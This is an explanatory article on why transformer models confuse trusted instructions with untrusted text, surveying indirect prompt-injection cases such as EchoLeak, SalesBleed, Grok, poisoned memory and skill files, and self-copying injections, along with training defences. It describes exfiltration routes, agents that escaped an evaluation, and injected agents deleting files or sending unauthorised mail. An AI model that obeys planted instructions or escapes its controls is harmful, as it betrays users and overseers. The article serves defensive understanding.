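# Why transformer models confuse trusted instructions with untrusted text, and what that means for security

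## How a model receives text and loses its source

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It produces a reply by repeating that step many times. Almost all current models use the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. Software companies now build these models into email clients, search engines and coding tools, often as agents, systems in which the model can take actions by calling other programs as well as answer. The text the model receives, called its prompt, then comes from several parties. The company that runs the application (the operator) writes standing rules, and the user types a request. The application adds whatever the task needs, such as a web page or an email, which almost anybody could have written.

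In security, a principal is a party on whose authority a system acts. The operator and user of a mail assistant are principals, but the sender of an incoming email is not. A text's provenance is where it came from. Text from a principal counts as trusted, and text that an outsider could have written as untrusted. Prompt injection is an attack in which untrusted text makes a model act as if a principal had instructed it.

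The pattern is older than language models. A confused deputy is a program that uses one party's authority on behalf of another who lacks it, because nothing in the program ties the authority to the request. In the standard example, a compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A customer without that permission names the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. A mail assistant is in a similar position because it can read and send the user's mail, while a stranger can only put text in the inbox. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats injection against an agent with tools as a problem of authorisation rather than of content.

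### From an email to a list of numbers

Suppose a user opens an email and asks the assistant to summarise it. The application holds the operator's rules, the user's request and the body of the email in separate variables, so the source of each is clear. But the model has a single input, so the application joins the three texts into one string.

Newer interfaces hide this step but still perform it. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to developers in 2023, it had them send a list of messages with metadata instead of plain text. The announcement, which Keshwani quotes, said that "under the hood" the model still received the input as a sequence of tokens. An OpenAI software package for the gpt-oss models lets programmers see the joining happen. They pass it messages labelled system, developer and user, and it returns one list of tokens.

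A token is a word or a piece of a word, the unit in which a model reads and writes. The tokeniser, a small program that runs before the network, splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each with its number in that vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German. A token has the same number whether it appears in the operator's rules or in a stranger's email.

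Each number then selects an embedding, the vector that represents the token inside the network. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes this lookup using a matrix with D columns and one row for each of the V tokens in the model's vocabulary, where token number x selects row x. The network also needs the order of the tokens. The original transformer added a second vector that encodes position, while some later models, including Llama 2, bring in position during attention instead. Either way, the network receives each token's identity and position. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that the embedding does not show whether the token belongs to something to execute or something to process, so a conventional model has to infer that from context.

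Attention is the operation that lets tokens affect one another. For each position the network multiplies the vector there by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key measures how well the two match, and the first position takes in the second one's value in proportion. For all positions at once the formula is

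$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values, and d_k is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. For a single position i, in a model that generates text from left to right, the result is

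$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Every q, k and v is computed from the vector at some position, using matrices that are the same for all positions. In the first layer, those vectors hold a token's content and position but not who wrote it. The formula's only rule about which tokens may influence which is based on order: a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so that the model cannot draw on text it has yet to produce. Every earlier token gets a weight above zero, because an exponential is always positive. When the model starts on its summary, it therefore weights a sentence in the email by the same calculation as the operator's rule. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) is one of several works that attribute prompt injection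 to this mechanism, observing that attention does not distinguish instructions from untrusted data.

A transformer stacks many such layers, and from the second layer on, each vector already contains information from earlier tokens. The network can therefore build up an estimate of where a passage came from using the words around it, but nothing in the arithmetic guarantees that the estimate is right.

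### Two requests, one string

How much the joining destroys is easiest to see with two harmless cases.

| | Instruction from the user | Text of the email |
|---|---|---|
| Case A | Summarise the following email. | Keep it to one sentence. The office closes at noon on Friday. |
| Case B | Summarise the following email. Keep it to one sentence. | The office closes at noon on Friday. |

In case A, the sender wants something kept short, perhaps a reply, and a good summary would mention that request. In case B, the user wants a short summary. If an application joins the user's request and the email with a space, both cases produce the same sixteen words, and therefore the same tokens in the same positions. The email could begin at any of the fifteen gaps between those words.

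Joining maps a pair (I, D) of instruction and data to a string s, and different pairs can produce the same s. The model's distribution over replies, p(y | s), depends only on s, so cases A and B get the same distribution regardless of the model's size or training. A better model would guess more accurately where the email starts, but an attacker tries to write an email that makes it guess wrong.

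Developers were building products this way in 2022. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) showed how to make a translation service by adding the user's text to a pre-written prompt, which was how developers used OpenAI's paid interface to GPT-3.

The original transformer had a structural boundary between input and output. One stack of layers, the encoder, processed the sentence to translate, and a second stack, the decoder, produced the translation. The model didn't need to separate instructions from data because its task was always translation. *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences* (2018) dropped the encoder, which almost halved the number of parameters, and joined input and output into one sequence with a special separator token between them. The paper reported that this made training on long sequences easier. Today's chat models are mostly decoders of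 this kind, and *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) ties their susceptibility to injection to this design, in which all input tokens enter one sequence and the architecture processes them uniformly.

### What role tags repair and what they leave open

A separator like the 2018 one could also resolve the ambiguous string. Chat models use reserved tokens called role tags to label each stretch of text as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool output. In the Llama 3 template, which Wu and colleagues reproduce, a header naming the role precedes each message and an end marker follows it. If the application puts the user's request under a user tag and the email under a tool tag, cases A and B become different sequences, with the dividing point marked in each.

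This works only if outsiders cannot produce the markers themselves, which the tokeniser can prevent. A role tag has its own number in the vocabulary, which only the application's template should insert. When somebody types the same characters into an email, the tokeniser can split them into several ordinary tokens. The project page for *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes this safeguard. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, includes a tokeniser with this setting; other tokenisers reject such text with an error. If the application handles this correctly, the sequence contains a record of its segments that no outsider can forge and that a few lines of ordinary code could read.

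The network has no separate code for handling role tags. It processes a role tag as a token with an embedding, and the tag influences later words through the same attention formula as any other token. The tag has meaning only because developers trained the model on it. For instance, Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* mentions that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on special tokens that mark off the parts of the prompt. The model also learns the order of authority among roles through training, since the attention formula contains no such ranking. *OpenAI harmony 响应格式*, a Chinese version of OpenAI's guide to the gpt-oss format, lists five roles and has the model resolve conflicts in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

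Wu and colleagues identify two further weaknesses. Only a few tokens carry the role information, so the signal may fade over a long input such as a novel. Attackers who learn the markers may also find ways to exploit them, which is a risk wherever an application fails to clean its inputs.

A tag can also be accurate and still mislead, because it identifies the channel through which text arrived, not its author. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), a document on intended model behaviour, used the user role both for what end users type and as "a catch-all for data" that the model is to receive. When a user pastes a paragraph from a website into the chat, that paragraph gets a user tag. Narisetty and colleagues count this among the limits of any labelling scheme, because the label is wrong from the start if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text.

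Part of this weakness is a historical accident. Around 2020, as Ye and colleagues recount, people got useful answers from GPT-3 by formatting prompts as scripts with named speakers. ChatGPT turned those typed names into reserved markers in 2022, and developers later added tags for tool results and private reasoning as each need arose. Ye and colleagues conclude that role tags "were a formatting trick that became the security architecture", a line Schneier (2026) highlighted in *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*.

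### Recorded, represented, binding

Arguments about prompt injection often run together three questions that have separate answers.

When text from different sources is joined into one plain string, the input doesn't record where each part came from, and no later step can restore that information. Reserved tags add a record of which channel each part came through.

The network represents the source of the email's words if its internal vectors for them differ, in some usable way, from the vectors the same words would have had in the user's own request. Even if the input records the source perfectly, later layers may make little use of that record. Researchers can look for this difference with role probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity.

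A model's behaviour is bound by the source of a text if the model declines to follow instructions in untrusted text, whatever that text contains. A model might correctly represent an email as outside material and still comply with it, much as a clerk can know that a letter comes from a stranger and still follow its instructions.

A model's behavior alone does not show whether it represented a text's role incorrectly or represented the role correctly but failed to apply the ranking of roles. Ye and colleagues make this point about earlier experiments, in which moving an instruction from one role to another often left the output unchanged. The difference matters for the remedy, because a clearer signal of source would help with the first fault but might not help with the second. Software around the model can also use the record of each text's source directly to restrict which actions the model's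 output can trigger, regardless of how the model processes the role tags.

### Why training pulls the other way

A network could in principle learn to treat role tags as decisive. Its training gives it reasons to rely on other things.

In pretraining, the long first phase of training, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. This text has no labels separating instructions from material to work on, as Zverev and colleagues note when they explain why one cannot simply learn two sets of embeddings. But forum posts, manuals, interviews and legal notices differ in style, and a model that can tell from the wording who is probably speaking will predict the next token better. By the time role tags first appear, the model has had a great deal of practice at inferring the speaker from wording, which an outsider can control in any text they supply.

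Developers then train the model to follow instructions, using examples of requests and good replies. In ordinary examples, text under the user tag also sounds like a user, so relying on the tag or the wording leads to the same reply, and the model isn't trained to favour the tag. If the documents in the examples contain no stray commands, the model also doesn't learn to ignore such commands. A model that followed every instruction in its prompt would score as well on these examples as one that first checked where each instruction appeared.

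Training assistants to be useful has the same effect. People ask them to work through the exercises in an attached file or to set up a program according to its manual, and an assistant that never acted on instructions in a document couldn't do either. Narisetty and colleagues describe the result as a model trained to follow instructions wherever they appear. Developers can add examples that teach the model to ignore instructions in hostile text, but these have to counteract a habit that the rest of the training rewards.

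### Databases and processors

Programs that query databases once had the same fault. They built queries by joining strings, placing text such as a name from a web form inside a fixed command in SQL, the usual query language. A visitor who typed fragments of SQL instead of a name could change what the command did, an attack known as SQL injection. Parameterised queries fixed this. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder, and the command's structure is settled before any outside text arrives. The visitor's text then fills the placeholder purely as a value, so it can contain any characters without becoming part of the command.

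Computer memory has a comparable history. Ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers learned to overrun a data area with bytes that the processor would then run as code. Non-executable memory gives each region a permission, which is stored separately from the bytes in that region. The processor checks the permission whenever it fetches an instruction and stops if the region is for data only, even if the bytes there are valid machine code. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) notes that each mechanism of this kind closed particular routes of attack and that a full defence needed several together. The paper also offers a proof that transformers cannot perfectly prevent injection without a similarly enforced separation of instructions and data.

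In both cases the machine stores the distinction where untrusted text cannot change it, and applies a fixed rule to it every time. A role tag meets the first condition if the tokeniser works correctly. It fails the second because the model processes the tag with learned weights that also respond to everything else in the prompt.

The fix for SQL injection is hard to copy because, as Narisetty and colleagues explain, it relies on a grammar that natural language lacks. SQL's grammar lets a parser separate commands from values, whereas the same sentence in natural language can be an order in one place and a quotation in another. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that, for this reason, prompt injection may never be fixed as completely as SQL injection was.

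The comparison with databases also gave the attack its name. Willison proposed "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside published examples of GPT-3 abandoning a translation task because of the contents of the text it was given to translate. Willison (2025) later credited the Twitter user @himbodhisattva, who had used the phrase in May 2022 when asking whether services built on GPT-3 were vulnerable to an equivalent of SQL injection. In his 2022 post, Willison wished for an interface with one parameter for the instruction and others for named blocks of data. A reader replied that one of OpenAI's models already accepted separate instruction and input fields, but that the input field was still vulnerable to injection. By April 2023, Willison thought this separation would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to achieve on existing architectures.

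These early cases were mostly direct, meaning that the person typing into the application was also the attacker. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues described attacks in which somebody else supplies the text, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They called this indirect prompt injection. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a code library and waits for the application to fetch them on behalf of an innocent user. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems, where page text that the user could not see was enough to affect the model. They argued that once an application retrieves outside material, having the model process that material is comparable to running a stranger's code.

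## What attackers do with the missing boundary

Prompt injection becomes a security breach in three steps: untrusted text enters the prompt, the model treats part of it as a request, and the application acts on the model's output using permissions that the user or operator granted. The model's mistake does no harm until the third step. The attacker doesn't need a password because the assistant is already logged in as the user.

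In *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) classify the outsider who plants such text as an external adversary. This attacker has the least access of any in their survey, but they consider the scenario highly realistic.

### Permissions set the damage

If a stranger's email gets a mail assistant to follow an instruction, the damage depends on what the assistant can read, what it can do and whether it can send anything out.

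| What the assistant can do | What the email can bring about |
|---|---|
| Read this one email and answer the user | A false or slanted summary |
| Also search the user's mailbox and files | Private material in an answer that only the user sees |
| Also send messages or load images from the web | Private material in the attacker's hands |
| Also delete files, make payments or run programs | Damage even if no data leaves |

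*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal private data through an AI assistant: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An assistant that lacks any one of them cannot leak private data in this way. Sabotage needs less, because an agent that can delete files or pay invoices can do harm without reading anything secret or sending anything to the attacker.

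The permissions that attackers exploit also make agents useful. OpenAI's browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas views pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser. OpenAI acknowledges in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the agent becomes a more valuable target as it helps with more tasks. Coding agents can do more because they run commands with the developer's own privileges, as Trent points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (2026). Kim and colleagues describe a general trade-off between flexibility and security. A later section covers ways to limit permissions.

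### Injection and jailbreaking

The user is the attacker in jailbreaking but usually the victim in indirect prompt injection. A jailbreaker tries to get the model to produce something its developer wants it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon.

The two attacks need different defences. A model that always recognised outside text and never obeyed it could still give in to a jailbreak, because that request comes from the user. Refusing every dangerous request would not stop every injection, since an injection can ask for an ordinary task. Forwarding a document, for example, is harmful here only because an attacker asked for it.

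Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in direct prompt injection, where the person typing attacks the operator, for example by talking a shop's chatbot into revealing its standing rules. An injection may also contain a jailbreak if its goal is something the model would refuse to do for anybody. Some techniques work for both. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security firm Adversa, developed an attack that stole chats from users of Grok, Elon Musk's AI assistant. According to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026), the same method has also got past safety rules in Google's Gemini.

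Writers define "prompt injection" differently. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Schneier's website, uses it for any method of tricking a model into doing what it normally would not, including jailbreaks. A narrower meaning that excludes jailbreaks is more useful here because only injection depends on the model confusing one party's text with another's.

### One email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

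EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much an attacker could achieve with a single email. Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, could read every email and file that its user could. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from the account of its discoverers at the security firm Aim Security.

The attacker had no access to Copilot and could only send email to the company. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question about internal work. To answer, the application searched the employee's mail and files and added relevant passages to the prompt, including the attacker's email. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, but it missed the email because the text read like a business request to a human colleague.

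Copilot could not send emails on its own, so the attack extracted data through the display of its answer. Following the planted instructions, Copilot put confidential data into the web address of an image. The chat window automatically requested the image when it displayed the answer, and the request contained the data. Two more safeguards should have prevented this. One removed outside links from answers but did not recognise a less common way of writing them. The other let the window load images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The employee didn't have to click anything and would have seen only what looked like a broken image.

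Aim Security's researchers reported the flaw privately in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the details became public on 11 June. Microsoft had no evidence that anyone had used the attack against a real victim.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI product in real use, though the only known attack on the product was carried out by researchers. Willison (2025), writing on the day of disclosure, described it as an extended version of a data theft pattern already familiar from a dozen other products. EchoLeak added a route past several defences that required no click. It also showed that a company can anticipate injection, install filters at several points and still leave a path through all of them.

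### A contact form and a web page

Similar attacks worked against other companies' products in 2026. In September, the security firm Zenity Labs disclosed SalesBleed, a set of three flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for running business agents. The attack started with a lead form, the web form that prospective customers use to contact a company. Anyone can fill one in, and the company's agent that reads the answers also has access to customer records. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that an attacker could use malicious text in the form to take control of the agent and steal those records without anyone having to click anything. Salesforce confirmed that it had fixed all three flaws by 19 August.

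Utevsky's attack on Grok started from a web page that the user asked Grok to summarise. Grok had access to the user's chats and could request web addresses, so the attack could take data from the chats and send it out through those requests. Grok's developer responded more slowly than Microsoft or Salesforce. It received a warning in June, but Grok was still leaking data when SC Media reported on the attack on 20 August.

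Attackers can do more with coding agents because these agents can run programs. Mozilla's 0DIN security team used Anthropic's Claude Code to show that a clean-looking code repository can expose a developer's credentials and open a connection that lets an attacker control the machine (eWeek, *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, July 2026).

### Injections in the wild

Security researchers carried out all of these attacks to show that they were possible. Evidence of injections aimed at the public is more recent and includes less information about their results.

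In an unusual case reported in early December 2026, the sender was a large company. A developer was using an AI agent to manage rented servers through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, some requests began to return a long English text addressed to the agent instead of the normal answer. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the text asked for the computer's login name, the developer's email address, the address of the project's code repository, and the agent's task, instructions and tools. The developer repeated the requests with a separate program that verified the server's certificate and still received the text. This pointed to Alibaba's own service rather than a tampered copy of the tool, although another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

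Alibaba Cloud confirmed that the responses were its own. It said they were a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, triggered by a high rate of requests, and that it would stop returning such countermeasures as prompts. That explanation doesn't fully fit the developer's tests, where a single request triggered the response if it carried the tool's identifier. The developer sent none of the information, and The Hacker News found no sign that any agent had sent it.

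The request came from a service that the user had chosen and that had proved its identity. A valid certificate shows who sent a response, but it doesn't give the sender the right to direct the agent. Alibaba couldn't access files on the developer's computer, but the agent could, so the request relied on the agent's permissions, as a stranger's attack would.

Other reports describe attackers who want money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. According to *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the security firm Check Point's detections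 of indirect injection rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost one per cent of all the prompts it observed.

Detection figures measure attempts rather than successes, and they can rise partly because detection has improved. Successes are harder to count. For example, a victim of EchoLeak would have had little reason to report a broken image.

News coverage also groups injection with incidents that would have happened even if the model had perfectly separated instructions from data. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how any browser extension could forge a click that made Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's email. The assistant was a confused deputy, but no text misled the model. The Miasma worm of June 2026, described in SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, put commands into configuration files that several coding tools run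 automatically, so it was ordinary malware. The agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from an OpenAI evaluation. Cross separates that incident from cases in which untrusted input steers an agent.

### Memory and skill files

In a simple chatbot, an injection lasts only as long as the conversation, because the planted text disappears with the prompt. Many agents now keep notes between sessions and load them into later prompts. If an injection gets the agent to save an instruction in its notes, the attacker's text returns in every session that loads them. It then looks like the agent's own memory, and unless the application stored the source with the note, nothing connects it to the email or web page it came from.

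Researchers at the security firm Tenable demonstrated attacks of this kind on ChatGPT. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities and techniques, including ways to make an attack persist and to extract private information from a user's memories and chat history.

Agents also load files whose purpose is to instruct them. A skill file explains how to do a task, and a file named AGENTS.md often holds a coding agent's working rules. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) explains that OpenClaw, a framework for running agents continuously, adds several such files to the prompt on every turn and that the agent can edit them. An attacker who plants or alters one of these files doesn't need to disguise an instruction as data. *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a case in October that relied on a planted AGENTS.md file.

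People often download skill files from public collections. The security firm Snyk audited 3,984 public skills in February 2026 and found at least one security problem in 36.8 per cent of them. That figure comes from IT168's *Agent安全危机，瑞数信息击破“致命三要素* (2026), a Chinese article promoting another firm's products. It covers all kinds of security problems, so the share of skills containing injections may be much smaller.

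Attackers can also put instructions in tool descriptions, which the agent reads to decide which tool to use. In April 2025, the security firm Invariant Labs built a tool described as supplying a random fact each day and connected it to an agent that also had WhatsApp access. The tool later changed its own description so that the agent sent the user's messages to an attacker's number. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool, so asking for approval gave no protection, as SmarterArticles points out.

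All this makes it harder to say which text is trusted. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, observe that memory, skills and exchanges with third parties are designed to carry instructions. It is also often unclear whether a request comes from the user, a third party, another agent or a file from an untrusted repository.

### Injections that spread between agents

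When agents exchange messages, the output of one becomes part of another's prompt, so a compromised agent can attack others. Shapira and colleagues saw an early form of this when they tested OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory environment for two weeks. According to Maiti's summary, a person who did not own the agent persuaded it to help write a "constitution" in an online document that outsiders could edit, and the agent's memory file linked to that document. Somebody later added malicious instructions to the document, and the agent tried to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails. The attacker could keep changing the agent's instructions by editing the document, without contacting the agent again.

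In June 2026, GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated system for finding weaknesses in its models, produced injections that copy themselves. The injected text made an agent carry out a harmful task and also reproduce the text in its output. OpenAI published the finding on 25 September. In the company's email example, which Cross describes, an agent that had to answer a message appended the whole original, including the injection, to its reply. In another example, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. The email and file tests used research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini, and a test in the workplace chat program Slack used GPT-5.5.

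In these simulations, each example showed one agent reproducing the text, not a chain of agents infecting one another. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulated tools. It responded by adding self-reproduction to the goals GPT-Red pursues in training, so that future models learn to resist it.

Whether such text would spread through real inboxes depends partly on how many agents read it and how often they copy it. Suppose each compromised agent sends the text to n people whose own agents read it, and a fraction p of those agents copy it onward. The number of newly compromised agents then multiplies by about np each round, so the attack grows as long as np is greater than 1. With 200 such recipients, it would grow if just over one agent in 200 copied the text. A worm, which is a program or text that spreads by copying itself, could therefore keep spreading even at a success rate too low to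 make a single attack attractive.

Attackers may not have many agents to target yet. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler sketched a scenario in August 2026 in which attackers have spent months or years collecting email addresses and other places where agents accept input, but hold back because too few people have connected an agent to their messages.

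## Teaching the boundary by training

When an application uses role tags correctly, the input already shows which channel each passage came through. The model only has to learn to use that information, which supporters of training see as an ordinary learning problem. Language models can distinguish a quotation from an assertion, or a joke from a threat, by cues much fainter than a reserved marker in a fixed place. On this view, they make too little use of the marker because few training examples have required it.

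Developers can supply such examples during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant. This method needs no new architecture, and the finished model runs as fast as before. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, fine-tuned a model with 70 billion parameters in seven hours on eight graphics processors. When asked to rephrase sentences worded as commands without carrying them out, the model did so correctly 78.9 per cent of the time, up from 19.8 per cent before the training.

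Models may learn part of the ranking without being trained specifically for it. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that much modern training text consists of conversation logs with role tags, in which assistants almost always obey the system message. A model learns from these logs to trust that role more. But a wrong label then does more damage, because hostile text under a privileged tag gains influence. The methods below all assume that the application correctly identifies and labels untrusted text.

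Most methods for training a model to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text follow four steps, which Kariyappa and Suh (2025) set out in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*. The developer ranks the sources of input, collects examples with conflicting instructions in different parts of the input, gives the model a signal of each part's rank, and trains it to favour the higher-ranked instructions.

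### A ranking of sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared existing language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The OpenAI team proposed training models to give system messages priority over user messages, and user messages priority over text from tools. Under this hierarchy, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should speak Spanish if a customer asks, but should not agree to act as a gardening assistant.

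Compatible and incompatible instructions need opposite training examples. For compatible ones, the researchers had a model split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into parts. They placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to reply as it would have to the whole request. For incompatible ones, they added a hostile instruction to the lower-ranked text and trained the model to reply as if it had never seen the addition. An attacking model, rewarded for confusing its target, wrote the hostile instructions placed in web search results.

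The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this material and compared it with a version given only the ordinary training. Resistance to attack rose by up to 63 per cent, and by up to 34 per cent on kinds of attack kept out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the ranking in the system message without the training worked much less well. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests on two tests that used innocent text resembling an attack or a probing question.

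### Delimiters and preferred replies

*StruQ* (2024) made a simpler distinction, between one instruction and one block of data. A program in front of the model puts each behind a reserved delimiter and removes any copies of the delimiters from the data. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes this filter. The developers fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains a planted instruction and the target reply answers only the real one. Unlike OpenAI's hierarchy, StruQ teaches the model to ignore every instruction in the data, including harmless ones.

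StruQ's training uses only good replies. *SecAlign* (2024) adds a bad reply to each example and trains the model to prefer the good one. Sizhe Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, is the first author of both papers and of two successors, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO.

One example in the Meta-SecAlign paper has the instruction to provide a recipe for a given dish. The data block should contain only the word "Omelette", but the researchers have added a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred reply is an omelette recipe, and the rejected reply is an account of where yoga came from. Nobody has to write or label either of them, because a model produces the first from the clean data and the second from the yoga question alone. The training then minimises this loss:

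$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

In this formula, x is the input with the planted question, y_w is the recipe, and y_l is the yoga answer. π_θ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a reply, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen copy from before the training assigns to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a scaling factor, usually 0.1.

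Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frozen copy gives the recipe a log probability of −60 and the yoga answer −50, making the yoga answer much more likely. At the start the two models assign the same probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Training then raises the recipe to −55 and lowers the yoga answer to −75. The bracket becomes 5 + 25 = 30, β scales this to 3, and the loss drops to about 0.05. The strength of each further correction is proportional to σ(−3), also about 0.05, compared with 0.5 at the start. This pair will therefore have little further effect on the model, and most of the remaining changes will come from other pairs.

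SecAlign's developers reported success rates near zero for both handwritten attacks and attacks optimised by a computer search. Attacks built with more knowledge of the defence have since succeeded much more often, as a later section explains. SecAlign's training examples always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, and as a side effect some models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's.

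Meta-SecAlign therefore puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. SecAlign took both replies from an older dataset, but Meta-SecAlign takes them from the model about to be trained, so that training doesn't push it towards another model's style.

The researchers tested the defence on Llama 3.3 70B with fixed sets of attacks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) fell from 14.7 per cent without the defence to 1.9 per cent with it. On SEP, which plants instructions in ordinary text tasks, it fell from 99.7 to 4.0 per cent. Utility, or how well the model does its normal work, dropped by at most 2.7 percentage points on any of eight benchmarks.

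### Training only the markers

If a model already has the ability to respect a boundary, it might need only a better marker. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LTBD*, put this to the test with "learnable trust-boundary delimiters". They add four new tokens to the vocabulary, which mark the beginning and end of the instruction I and of the data D:

$$x=[t_{IB};\;I;\;t_{IE};\;t_{DB};\;D;\;t_{DE}]$$

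Training changes only the embeddings of these four tokens. Llama 3.1 8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers, so training adjusts 16,384 numbers, compared with about eight billion in the whole model. Half of the examples contain no attack. In every example, the loss increases the probability of the reply that the original model gives to the clean data. In examples with an attack, a second term also makes that reply more probable than the one the original model gives when attacked.

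Zhao and colleagues compared the method with StruQ and SecAlign on several small models. The table shows their results for Llama 3 8B, again with fixed attacks. The last column gives the share of answers that a judge model preferred to GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Defence | Attack success on AlpacaFarm | Attack success on SEP | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 74.5% | 33.8% |
| StruQ | 0% | 0.4% | 27.9% |
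| SecAlign | 0% | 3.1% | 27.0% |
| LTBD | 0% | 2.0% | 35.7% |

The ranking of the methods varies with the model. On Falcon3 7B, for example, 35.4 per cent of the SEP attacks succeeded against SecAlign and 1.6 per cent against LTBD.

The effect of the tokens' position is more informative than the ranking. When the researchers put all four tokens at the start of the prompt, 33.8 per cent of SEP attacks still succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. When they put them at the boundaries, using the same basic loss, 3.4 per cent succeeded. Since the weights never changed, the original model must already have had some capacity to treat the two regions differently, and four vectors at the boundaries were enough to bring it out. This is good evidence that models can learn the boundary, at least in short text tasks.

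The same team also tried attacks that forge the delimiters, and at most 0.5 per cent succeeded. But the training data included the same five patterns of forgery, so the test provides little evidence of how well LTBD would resist unfamiliar ones.

### Harder attacks in training

OpenAI has concentrated on making the training attacks harder. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, built a dataset for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and a score strengthens the better ones. They state the hierarchy as a rule about sets of replies. The model goes through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest. B_i is the set of replies still allowed after source i, and C_i is the set of replies that would satisfy that source's instructions:

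$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1}\cap C_i\neq\varnothing\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user asks for an answer in Spanish, many replies satisfy both instructions, so the model follows the request. If the user asks for the PIN, no reply satisfies both, so the model ignores the request.

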